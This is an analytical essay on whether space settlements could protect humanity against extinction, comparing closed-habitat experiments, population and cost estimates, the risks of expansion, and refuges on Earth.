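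The worst problem was the air. Over 16 months, oxygen fell from about 21 per cent to about 14 per cent, roughly equivalent to the air at an altitude of 3,000 metres or more, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen faster than the plants made it. A rise in carbon dioxide should have revealed this, but much of the gas the microbes released reacted with the building's concrete. The designers had not expected this. In a small sealed system, an unnoticed process that would hardly matter in the open air can upset the balance within months.

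NASA planned a large test habitat called BIO-Plex but dropped it. China then developed the idea, drawing partly on NASA's published plans (*Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*), and built Lunar Palace 1, a 500-cubic-metre habitat at Beihang University in Beijing. In its first long test, three people lived there for 105 days with 69 square metres of crops. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that the plants could absorb all the carbon dioxide from a crew of one man and two women but not from a crew of three men, so changing two of the three people was enough to upset the balance.

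The second test, Lunar Palace 365, lasted 370 days in 2017 and 2018. Two groups, each of two men and two women, took turns living in the habitat, the first for 60 days, the second for 200 and the first again for 110 (*Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*). They grew more than 35 kinds of crop and kept an insect room, according to *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment*. Turyshev reports that the habitat regenerated all its oxygen and all the water people used, and 98.2 per cent of its materials overall.

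This is the best result so far. A person uses about 5.5 kilograms of oxygen, water and dry food a day, so a settlement that failed to recycle 1.8 per cent of that would need roughly 36 kilograms of new material per person each year, or 36 tonnes for 1,000 people. Settlers might mine that much, but they would find it harder to replace what the Beijing habitat received from outside, including electricity, pumps, lamps and spare parts. None of these habitats had to make its own equipment, housed children or ran long enough to wear out most of its machinery.

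Martian soil contains toxic salts called perchlorates, which made up about half a per cent of its weight where the Phoenix lander sampled it. Microbes can break them down, but in one experiment that Turyshev describes, the microbes improved over the first three rounds of treatment and then almost stopped working in the fourth and fifth. Settlers could avoid the problem at first by growing crops in water.

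### Pregnancy and childhood in low gravity

A settlement whose people could not have healthy children would last about one lifetime, however good its machines were. Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent as strong as on Earth, and gravity on the Moon is 17 per cent as strong. Nobody knows whether a child can develop normally in either place.

Most of what researchers know about the effects of low gravity concerns adults. A year after returning from long flights, nine of 17 astronauts had not fully regained the bone density in their shins. Mice that spent 25 or 26 days at lunar gravity, in a centrifuge on the space station, had 28 to 30 per cent less spongy bone in the thigh than mice on the ground. In another experiment, mice at two thirds of Earth's gravity kept their muscle function, but mice at one third kept only some of it. Martian gravity is only a little above the level at which the mice lost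 some muscle function, but muscle in mice is weak evidence about hearts, eyes or pregnancy in people.

Experiments on reproduction have covered only parts of the process:

- Two-cell mouse embryos grew on the space station for four days and reached the stage just before they would implant in the womb.
- Freeze-dried mouse sperm kept on the station for nearly six years produced healthy-looking young after researchers used it on Earth.
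- Pregnant rats have spent part of a pregnancy in orbit and given birth on the ground.

No mammal is known to have been conceived, grown to adulthood and reproduced away from Earth, and no person has been pregnant in space. In a worrying recent study, female mice that had spent 42 days in orbit conceived almost normally after they returned, but their daughters had fewer litters and pups, and their granddaughters also had fewer eggs in reserve. The study could not separate the effects of weightlessness from those of radiation or the stress of launch and landing, and Turyshev wants other teams to repeat it.

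He proposes testing mice at six levels of gravity, from none to Earth's, through whole life cycles. With 69 animals of each sex at each level, this would take 828 animals, or more because litter mates resemble each other. Researchers could learn a good deal from this within 10 to 20 years. Human evidence would take longer, since children born on Mars, who could not consent to the experiment, would have to grow up and have children before anyone could be confident.

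If Martian gravity turned out to be too weak, people could live in rotating habitats. At two turns a minute, a habitat in space would need a radius of 224 metres to match Earth's gravity. One running on a track on Mars would need a radius of about 207 metres and floors tilted by 68 degrees. That seems possible, but it would add large moving machines to the systems that must never fail for long.

Radiation is easier to deal with. The surface of Mars receives about 232 millisieverts a year, roughly 100 times the natural background on Earth. Three metres of rock would cut that to about 3 millisieverts. Under Turyshev's target of no more than 10 millisieverts a year, settlers living behind that much rock could spend about 270 hours a year outside. A full-time outdoor job would take more than seven times as long, so robots would have to do most of the outdoor work.

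### How many people it would take

Estimates of the smallest workable settlement run from a few dozen people to a million or more, mostly because they measure different things. The lowest come from models that still assume deliveries. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulates settlers who need two skills for each of four constant tasks (air, water, food and waste), cope with accidents, and receive supply ships every 18 months. The researchers ran the model for 28 simulated years with starting groups of 10 to 170 people. They counted a group as stable if it stayed at 10 or more, or recovered to that number before the next ship. Every group that started with more than 50 people stayed above 10 throughout, and a closer look at smaller groups suggested that 22 might be enough. The model covers only the staffing of an outpost, and the researchers note that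 they have no real colony to check it against.

In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti estimated the smallest number of settlers who could survive with no help from Earth. He compared the hours of work needed for survival with the hours the settlers would have available. A larger group needs less work per person because many people can share one tool or one water plant. Under his assumptions, the two totals are equal at 110 people. This labour estimate is sensitive to how much the settlers have to make and how long each item takes.

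One way to test whether a settlement has enough people is to count the jobs that somebody must do around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and Turyshev assumes that a person can work 1,800 of them after leave and training, so each of these jobs takes nearly five people. If about 60 per cent of the settlers are of working age, a group of 110 has 66 workers, enough to fill 13 such jobs and nothing else. The settlers would also have to farm, teach, make things and look after the sick. Automation could take over many of these jobs, but it would add to the equipment that the group has to maintain.

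Genetic estimates give the group size needed to avoid inbreeding, without accounting for labour. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a nearby star and found that 98 people could be enough, if strict rules governed who had children with whom. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith had recommended at least 14,000 people, and preferably 40,000, for a voyage of only about five generations. He wanted the travellers to keep most of the genetic variety of a normal human population and to survive a disaster on the way. Turyshev concludes that such work does not give a single founding number, because the number depends on family sizes, mating rules and how related the founders are.

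The standard formula for inbreeding after G generations is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᴳ

where Nₑ is the effective population size. F is about 6 per cent for the child of first cousins and 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister. With an Nₑ of 400, F reaches 5 per cent after 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, and Turyshev estimates that this would lower survival by 7 to 12 per cent. If all of Salotti's 110 people counted towards Nₑ, which is generous, F would reach 17 per cent. The same relation would then lower survival by 22 to 34 per cent.

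Frozen sperm and embryos could bring in genes from thousands of people who never left Earth, as long as the freezers and clinics kept working. Inbreeding would also take centuries to build up, which would give the settlers time to increase their numbers, so genes are a less pressing limit than labour. A small settlement would run into trouble sooner from swings in the number of births. In Turyshev's example, a settlement of 1,000 has about 13 births a year. If births fall by a quarter for five years, the population barely changes at first, but 20 years later a quarter fewer people reach working age each year, and they in turn have fewer children.

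Musk estimates that it would take a million people to run a whole industrial economy, but he has not published a calculation for this as detailed as Salotti's. By Turyshev's figures, a million residents would need 30 million tonnes of equipment, 50 square kilometres of crops under lamps and about 19.5 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. If settlers arrived evenly over a century and all the equipment came from Earth, ships would have to deliver 105 million tonnes, more than two thirds of it to replace worn-out equipment. In the last year there would be 100 passenger flights and about 18,000 cargo landings.

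Even a million may be too few. Estonia has 1.3 million people and imports its computer chips, most of its medicines and nearly all of its cars. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining present technology would take at least 100 million people, because it relies on so many specialists. Settlers could get by with fewer if they accepted simpler products, but they would still need electronics, drugs and airtight buildings from the first day. They might also lose difficult skills, as in Henrich's model.

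Robots might change these numbers more than anything else. In one published plan that Turyshev re-examined, a starting set of 7.7 tonnes of machines makes 24.5 tonnes of parts a year, and later sets build more machines. When he assumed slower printers, less sunlight and a fifth of the parts failing inspection, output fell to 2.2 tonnes a year. This falls far short of showing that the plan would fail, because later machines might be better. Artificial intelligence is improving quickly and could supply much of the expertise a small settlement would lack. But the machines would still have to replace their own chips, bearings and sensors, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

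### Present plans

SpaceX, which had long aimed for Mars, announced in February 2026 that it would focus on the Moon. Wicho (2026), in *SpaceX aparca lo de ir a Marte para centrarse en la Luna*, linked the change to pressure from NASA and from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, which had just suspended its short tourist flights to work on Moon missions. Musk said SpaceX could build a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years.

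By July Musk had put Mars back on the schedule. He hoped to send the first cargo to both the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026, astronauts to the Moon in two to three years, and people to Mars within five. He expected a self-sufficient city on the Moon within ten years and thousands of people on Mars within 10 to 12 (钛媒体, *马斯克绘太空蓝图*). He also talked about taking tens of thousands of people to the Moon in the next decade, and admitted that this was an outrageous number when only a dozen had ever been there (Folk 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). In August he told investors that SpaceX planned to build satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

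At Turyshev's 30 tonnes per resident, equipping 10,000 permanent residents would take roughly 300,000 tonnes, or 3,000 landings of 100 tonnes each, about six a week for ten years. Local materials could replace much of this mass, especially for shielding and buildings. But an audit in March 2026 found that a single Starship landing for NASA would need more than ten refuelling flights, and SpaceX had not yet shown that it could transfer the very cold fuel between ships in orbit.

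Independence is harder to achieve on the Moon than on Mars, even though the Moon is closer and ships can leave for it far more often. The Moon has almost no air to supply nitrogen and carbon, and at most sites the night lasts two weeks. Supplying 10 megawatts from batteries through one night would take over 13,000 tonnes of cells, so a city would probably need nuclear reactors or a sunnier site near a pole.

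Water may be less of an obstacle than some reports suggest. *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years* (Rabie, 2026) describes a study which found that a city of over a million people would use up the Moon's estimated 600 million tonnes of ice in a little over two years. That is almost 300 tonnes per person a year, or about 800 litres a day, which implies very little recycling. If the city recycled 98 per cent of its household water and lost 1 per cent of the water passing through its crops, Turyshev's figures imply a loss of about 0.85 tonnes per person a year, and the ice would last around 700 years. Rocket fuel and industry would shorten this, perhaps by a lot. It is also uncertain how much of the ice is in a form people could mine.

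NASA's plans are more modest. It aims to test its landers in orbit in 2027, on Artemis III, and to land two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in early 2028, on Artemis IV. In October 2026 it announced that it and its partners were speeding up lander development (Beckinger 2026, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*). It will choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin designs after testing, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

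NASA and the US Department of Energy also agreed in January 2026 to develop a reactor for the Moon by 2030. NASA has asked companies for designs that produce at least 100 kilowatts. A settlement of 1,000 people that made its own equipment would need about 195 such reactors. Turyshev considers a first crewed Mars landing between 2036 and 2046 possible, but probably not a safe basis for planning. That landing would bring a small adult crew who relied on Earth for nearly everything.

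## New dangers from space expansion, and the alternative of refuges on Earth

A settlement that could survive without Earth is probably many decades away, and trying to build one might make people less safe by bringing new weapons and new reasons for war. Governments might save more lives by spending the money on shelters, food stores and prevention on Earth.

Turyshev allows for new dangers by subtracting the risk they add from the benefit. In his earlier example, the settlement lowers the chance of extinction over a century by 0.63 percentage points. If expansion also created a 0.63 per cent chance that a weapon or war would destroy both worlds, the two effects would roughly cancel out.

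### War between distant settlements

The philosopher Émile Torres, who published as Phil Torres at the time, argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that spreading through the galaxy would probably lead to constant conflict. Torres summarised the argument for general readers in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Settlers on different worlds would slowly evolve into different species, or do so sooner if they altered their bodies and brains. They would also develop different languages, religions and politics. Eventually they might be unable to guess each other's intentions, and some might doubt that the others could feel pain.

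Peoples who cannot read each other's intentions tend to arm themselves, and each then sees the other's weapons as a sign of a coming attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when both sides want peace. Within a country, a government that punishes violence removes much of the fear. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power the Leviathan. Torres thinks nobody could set one up across star systems. A call for help from the star Gliese 581 would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to arrive.

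Torres doubts that deterrence would work either. A threat to retaliate is only credible if the victim can tell who attacked and still has weapons. Among billions of species with weapons that nobody can yet imagine, neither condition would be certain to hold, so a frightened settlement might strike first. Torres concludes that people should put off colonising space for as long as possible.

Ćirković wrote *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* in reply to Torres. His most convincing point is that Torres treats a town on Mars, an empire of nearby stars and a civilisation spread over many galaxies as the same project. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects that Torres describes. He calls it naive to think that a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly conflict any more than life on Earth will. Human history supports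 him on the first point, since people whose ancestors lived apart for some 50,000 years still belong to the same species.

*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) uses Kevin Kohler's analysis of how far a government can extend its control. From the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, Kohler estimated that a government can control places that messages can reach within about three months and an army within about six. Messages reach Mars in minutes, but they take over four years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Troops would take about six months or more to travel to Mars, and waiting for a good launch date could add about two years. A government on Earth could therefore easily send orders to Mars but would struggle to enforce them with soldiers.

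Ćirković also doubts that wars between stars would ever make sense. An attacker would have to carry everything across trillions of kilometres to fight well-supplied defenders at home. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the attacker had come to take. Even if people had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, a billion or more would be free for anyone who wanted their resources. He is scornful of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, which Torres had mentioned. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and the stars would need at least ten million years to drift apart.

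These are good reasons not to expect wars of plunder, but Torres worries mostly about wars started out of fear. Someone who only wants to destroy a neighbour does not need an army or supplies. A one-tonne object travelling at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as 100 million tonnes of TNT, so any civilisation that could send fast ships to other stars could also devastate planets there. Defenders might have little warning. Ćirković expects future minds to have left behind the aggression that evolution gave humans, but even minds without it could fear a neighbour's weapons.

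Ćirković's remaining objection is that Torres's argument also applies to Earth. Torres blames conflict on diversity, but people are likely to become much more diverse even if they never leave, because they will be able to alter their minds and bodies here too. Opponents on one planet are also much easier to reach. Ćirković argues that Torres's reasoning would therefore justify a repressive government that kept everyone on Earth alike, which he finds repugnant.

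Ćirković's criticism is only partly fair. Torres's argument relies on distance as well as diversity, and on Earth a shared government can keep the peace among very different people without making them the same. Still, Torres was willing to give up some freedom for peace, and Ćirković is right to ask how much. He also points out that Torres assumes there are no other advanced species. If there were, and if spreading through space made species violent, people who stayed on Earth would be easy to attack.

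### Dangers that could come early

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres's article, worries about expansion within the solar system as well as to distant stars. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that the most important result of the space age so far is the long-range missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. Gottlieb lists six ways Deudney expects expansion to endanger everyone. It would create new opportunities for war, turn asteroids into weapons, loosen the controls on dangerous technology, help tyrants, divide humanity into peoples alien to each other, and bring unforeseen hazards.

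The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised the worry about asteroids before Deudney's book, warning in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. NASA first tested such a technique in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the time it takes to orbit a larger one by 33 minutes. Gottlieb replies that defenders based around the solar system could reach dangerous asteroids sooner, so settlement might lower the overall risk of an impact.

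That would be true only if deliberate impacts stayed extremely unlikely. Ord estimates that asteroids and comets have about a one in a million chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects in a century. If settlers removed that risk but created a two in a million chance of somebody aiming an asteroid at Earth, people would be worse off. An asteroid is a poor weapon for winning a war, though, because it could take years to arrive, astronomers might see it coming, and the victims could try to push it off course. It would appeal mainly to somebody who wanted to kill everyone on Earth, and a settlement on Mars would be some protection against that.

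Other weapons are less speculative. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit or build military bases on the Moon, but it does not forbid conventional weapons in orbit. A larger space industry would have more satellites, fuel depots and mines to protect from attack by rivals.

Deudney also expects settlers to drop restraints that apply on Earth, and gives superintelligent AI as an example. Gottlieb finds this example odd because AI would threaten the settlers too. People will also probably develop it before or alongside any settlement, so rules in space would come too late to make much difference.

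Tyranny is more of a problem for the first towns. In a sealed town, whoever controls the air can threaten everyone. Gottlieb answers that many freedoms people take for granted depend on conditions on Earth, and that it may be a mistake to judge life in space by those freedoms. Settlers might well agree to strict rules about airlocks, but they would have trouble removing a ruler who used those rules for other purposes, since they could not go outside and in most cases could not go home.

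Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, adds dangers that involve no enemy. States busy with space might neglect existing threats, or they might speed up technology in general and so invent new threats faster. People born in a settlement might live much worse lives than people on Earth. His example, which Gottlieb describes, has two billion people on Venus with lung disease after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars with weak bones and radiation damage. Gottlieb responds that most moral theories would still prefer this future if those lives were worth living. That does not make it acceptable to the people concerned, who would have had no say.

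Kovic also expects wars of independence. Early settlements would be too dependent on Earth to rebel, but a town that could survive without Earth could also break away. It would therefore become able to secede at about the same time as it became useful as insurance against extinction. Such a war would most likely destroy the settlement, because a sealed town is much easier to destroy than a planet of eight billion people. That would be a disaster for the settlers, but it would not make people on Earth more likely to go extinct.

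| Danger | One town on the Moon or Mars | Many settlements around other stars |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of threats on Earth | From the first large budget | Less relevant by then |
| Asteroids or spacecraft as weapons | Yes, perhaps before the town exists | Yes, and much more powerful |
| Rulers who control the air | Yes | Yes, wherever people live in sealed habitats |
| War of independence | Once the town can live without Earth | Less likely, since Earth could hardly stop them |
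| Division into separate species | Not for many thousands of years, unless settlers alter themselves | Likely in time |
| No government able to keep the peace | Not at first, though troops would take months | Yes |
| Miserable lives for those born there | Yes, if low gravity or radiation harms them | Depends on the settlement |
| Meeting hostile aliens | No likelier than now | Likelier |

Torres's main argument is therefore weak against a single town and much stronger against a galaxy of settlements. Deudney's worries about weapons and tyranny, and Kovic's about priorities, apply from the beginning. Kovic still thinks settlement is worthwhile if people work to reduce the risks, and wants governments to start making rules early. Gottlieb also leans towards settlement, without much confidence.

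### Refuges underground, at sea and on islands

People could also build a backup for humanity on Earth. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* that people in a good refuge should be able to live in complete isolation from the Earth's surface, which the paper calls surface independence. Such a refuge would have to be underground, underwater or off Earth.

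Some of the other qualities on their list are hard to combine. A secret refuge is safer from desperate outsiders, but people who need to get in might not find it. Because a disaster might come without warning, somebody should live there all the time, so it has to be pleasant enough for people to stay. It also needs enough founders to repopulate the world, along with seeds, tools and books.

Food is less of an obstacle for a refuge on Earth than for a settlement on Mars. At the rate Turyshev uses for settlers, 100 people would eat about 23 tonnes of dry food a year. A ten-year supply would fit into roughly ten large shipping containers, though people would have to replace it as it aged. Growing the food underground would be much harder. By Turyshev's figures, the lamps for 100 people's crops would use about 600 kilowatts, nearly all of which would turn into heat. Baum and colleagues suggest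 getting rid of heat through the surrounding rock or groundwater, or by building inside a glacier. People could also make food chemically, which takes less energy than growing it, though it might not taste as good.

Many places and communities already serve as partial refuges. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) reports that Switzerland had shelter places for its entire population, with a million to spare, and that the communal bunkers held enough food for four and a half months. American nuclear submarines carry over 100 people and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 peoples live without modern technology and have little contact with outsiders who could infect them.

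Beckstead argues that a new refuge is worth building only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover in a way nobody outside could. Few catastrophes meet all these conditions. A hostile AI would probably find the refuge. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere. After a nuclear war or a volcanic winter, the few people in a refuge would add little to the survivors, food and skills outside. Beckstead found only two dangers that might plausibly leave a refuge's occupants as the sole survivors: a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive dust. He was sceptical even of these, partly because isolated peoples might survive them too.

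A settlement on Mars would have to pass the same test, and a hostile AI might defeat it too. Gottlieb notes that refuges on Earth would not protect against a massive asteroid, but this depends on the asteroid's size. The impact 66 million years ago caused darkness that lasted only years, so people underground with ten years' food might survive a similar impact elsewhere on Earth. Only a far larger impact, or lasting damage to the whole planet, would clearly require people to be on another world.

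Islands are a cheaper option. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018), Alexey Turchin and Brian Green find that islands could protect people against many lesser dangers, especially diseases, but are exposed to tsunamis and to infections that birds carry. Boats and aircraft can also reach them, so they are only partly independent of the surface. The best choice might be a very remote island with shelters dug into the rock or built under the sea. Some remote islands already have research stations, and converting them would cost far less than building a base on the Moon. In an earlier paper, Turchin and Green proposed using nuclear submarines, which already make their own oxygen and fresh water, but whose crews rely on food loaded in port.

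A pandemic refuge may not have to be remote. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2023) examines China and Western Australia, which both kept COVID-19 infections low for two years. Western Australia is one of the most isolated places with a modern economy, while China has land borders with 14 countries. According to *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022), the two cases show that refuges are feasible. This slightly overstates the evidence. COVID-19 killed only a small share of those it infected, and when China lifted its controls in December 2022, the virus spread through most of the country within weeks. A refuge against a far deadlier disease would have to keep its borders closed until everyone inside had a vaccine or the disease had died out.

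### When a settlement is worth the extra cost

Turyshev compares a settlement with an alternative on Earth, which could be a refuge, a food reserve or a programme to prevent the disaster. Leaving aside other benefits, such as science, the settlement is the better choice only if

V × p × (q − e) > extra cost

Here p is the chance of an event that would otherwise kill everyone on Earth, q is the chance that the settlement would survive it, and e is the share of the danger that the alternative would remove. V is the value society puts on avoiding extinction, in the same units as the cost.

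Turyshev supposes that the alternative would remove half the danger and that the settlement would cost one thousandth of V more. A settlement with a 90 per cent chance of surviving would then add 40 percentage points of protection, and would be worth the extra money only if p exceeded 0.001 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25 per cent. With a 60 per cent chance of surviving, it would add only 10 points, and p would have to exceed 1 per cent. If the alternative protected people at least as well as the settlement, no value of p would justify paying more for the settlement.

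These numbers are for a settlement that is ready at once. If the settlement instead takes 30 years while the refuge is ready immediately, and the danger is still spread evenly over a century, the settlement's protection averages only 63 per cent and the threshold rises from 0.25 to about 0.77 per cent. If the settlement took more than about 44 years to become independent, the refuge would do better over the century even if both cost the same. The settlement does better over a longer period. Over 500 years, one that took a century to build would still offer 72 per cent protection, provided that people kept it going.

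The value of V is a moral judgement. If the extra cost were $1 trillion, Turyshev's ratio would mean that society valued avoiding extinction at $1,000 trillion, roughly eight or nine years of world economic output. People who care about all the generations that might follow would put V much higher, which would make almost any price seem worth paying, for refuges as well as for space settlements. The useful comparison is how much danger each option removes for the same money, which does not depend on V.

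The cost of a settlement depends heavily on launch prices. Gottlieb gives a price of $2,720 per kilogram to low Earth orbit for SpaceX's Falcon 9, and a target of $10 for its successor, Starship. At the Falcon 9 price, just getting Turyshev's 105 million tonnes for a city of a million people into orbit would cost about $286 trillion, more than two years of world output. At $10 per kilogram it would cost about $1 trillion, and the rest of the project would cost more than the launches.

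Baum and colleagues think that refuges off Earth could become much more cost-effective if they shared missions that governments and companies would fly anyway. Ord argues, and Gottlieb repeats, that money for space would not all come from the small sums now spent on preventing extinction, and that excitement about space might even attract more money for that purpose. These arguments are fair when the money is private or would go to space anyway, but they are less help to a government deciding how to spend a fixed safety budget.

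Refuges on Earth and settlements in space can be combined. If a refuge halved a 1 per cent danger, half a percentage point would remain, and an independent settlement with a 90 per cent chance of surviving would remove 0.45 points of that. Without the refuge, the same settlement would remove 0.9 points. Building the refuge first therefore halves the settlement's benefit but does not eliminate it.

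The best alternative to a settlement also varies with the danger. Turyshev suggests deflection for asteroids, protected food and energy supplies for disasters that block sunlight, and containment for pandemics. A settlement has to do better than the best available measure against each danger.

### Leaving the bill to later generations

Nearly all the people who paid for a space settlement would be dead before it could protect anyone. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, thinks this makes it especially hard for democracies to build one. He cites an estimate that it would take at least a century to be able to grow food for a million people on Mars, even with a diet of plants, insects and laboratory-grown meat.

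Economists discount future benefits, treating them as worth less the longer people have to wait for them. At 5 per cent a year, well-being in 100 years counts for only 0.76 per cent as much as well-being today. Gottlieb thinks it is wrong to discount people's lives just because they come later. He notes that discounting could justify somebody's death from cancer today so that Cleopatra could have had an extra dessert.

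But people do seem to discount lives. In a 1992 telephone survey, Maureen Cropper and colleagues found that respondents would give up 45 lives a century later to save one now, and another study put the figure as high as 243. The answers depend heavily on wording. When Shane Frederick asked people to state how many future lives would be equally good, instead of having them choose between two programmes, the typical ratio was about three to one. Discounting is therefore real but hard to measure, and it may partly reflect how distant future people feel rather than time itself.

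A high discount rate can reverse the comparison between a settlement and a refuge. If a refuge removes half the danger at once and a settlement removes 90 per cent after 30 years, the settlement does about a quarter more good over a century without discounting. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the refuge does about two and a half times as much good, because most of the settlement's benefits come too late to count for much.

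Even a generation that cared about the future might leave the work to the next one. Lower extinction risk would benefit everyone who ever lives, but whoever acts first bears the cost, and later generations can't reward or punish their ancestors. Each generation has the same reason to wait. Countries face a similar temptation. The United States, for example, has under 5 per cent of the world's people, so any protection it paid for would mostly benefit others.

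One standard remedy for discounting the future is to find benefits that come sooner, as when governments cut emissions partly for cleaner air. Gottlieb doubts that this works for settlement, because mining the Moon or the asteroids needs robots and perhaps a small outpost, but not a self-sufficient town. The Apollo programme is a weak precedent too, because it was mainly a race against the Soviet Union, and by 1972 over 60 per cent of Americans in one survey thought the country was spending too much on space. Discounting also affects refuges on Earth, but they can benefit the people who pay for them. Switzerland, for example, built shelters for its own citizens, who could have needed them within their lifetimes.

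Gottlieb concludes that the conditions that make settlement most likely could also make it go badly. People would probably stop discounting the future if an asteroid were three years away, but a settlement built in three years would be a disaster. A dictatorship obsessed with lasting forever might also plan far enough ahead, but its settlers would have even less freedom than life in space already allows. To avoid these outcomes, he supports proposals by Tyler John and William MacAskill for citizens' assemblies, or even a separate house of parliament, whose only task would be to represent future generations.

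His argument is about democracies with short election cycles, so it barely applies to a company whose founder wants to go to Mars and can pay for much of the work. SpaceX can partly ignore voters' impatience, but it still needs customers and investors, and its change of emphasis from Mars to the Moon in 2026 suggests that it cannot ignore rewards that come sooner.

### Expansion on condition that Earth benefits

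Critics also fear that the hope of settling other worlds will make people careless about Earth. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, who wrote *A City on Mars* (2023), think settlement will not give humanity a second home any time soon. Lo Sapio (2026), in *Positive Cosmic Redundancy Principle*, takes the worry about carelessness seriously but also thinks it better for humanity to die out later than sooner. He proposes that people should put protecting Earth first and may invest in settlement as an additional safeguard, as long as this strengthens their duties to Earth.

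He sets four tests, and a programme has to pass all of them:

1. Its sponsors must already meet a minimum standard of care for the Earth, including real policies in line with the Paris Agreement on climate change.
2. It must bring measurable benefits on Earth, such as better water recycling in dry regions, and independent auditors must check them.
3. Its sponsors must not present it as a "Planet B" that could replace Earth.
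4. It must respect international space law, including the ban on national claims to territory in the Outer Space Treaty.

He suggests trying the tests on NASA's Artemis programme. On a strict reading, Artemis would fail the first test, because the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. The fourth test is also hard to pass if it includes the Moon Agreement of 1979, which treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of humankind. No country that has launched people on its own rockets has ratified the agreement.

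The test assumes that talk of a "Planet B" makes people care less about the Earth. This is plausible, but someone would need to measure it. The effect could also be the opposite, since learning how hard it is to keep a few people alive on Mars might make the Earth seem more precious.

Lo Sapio's principle sets conditions for when a government may spend money on settlement, but doesn't cover whether a refuge would be a better use of the money. A programme could pass all four tests and still fail Turyshev's comparison. Refuges would pass most of the tests easily, because a store of food, a sealed shelter or a better quarantine station would be on Earth and could be useful in smaller disasters.
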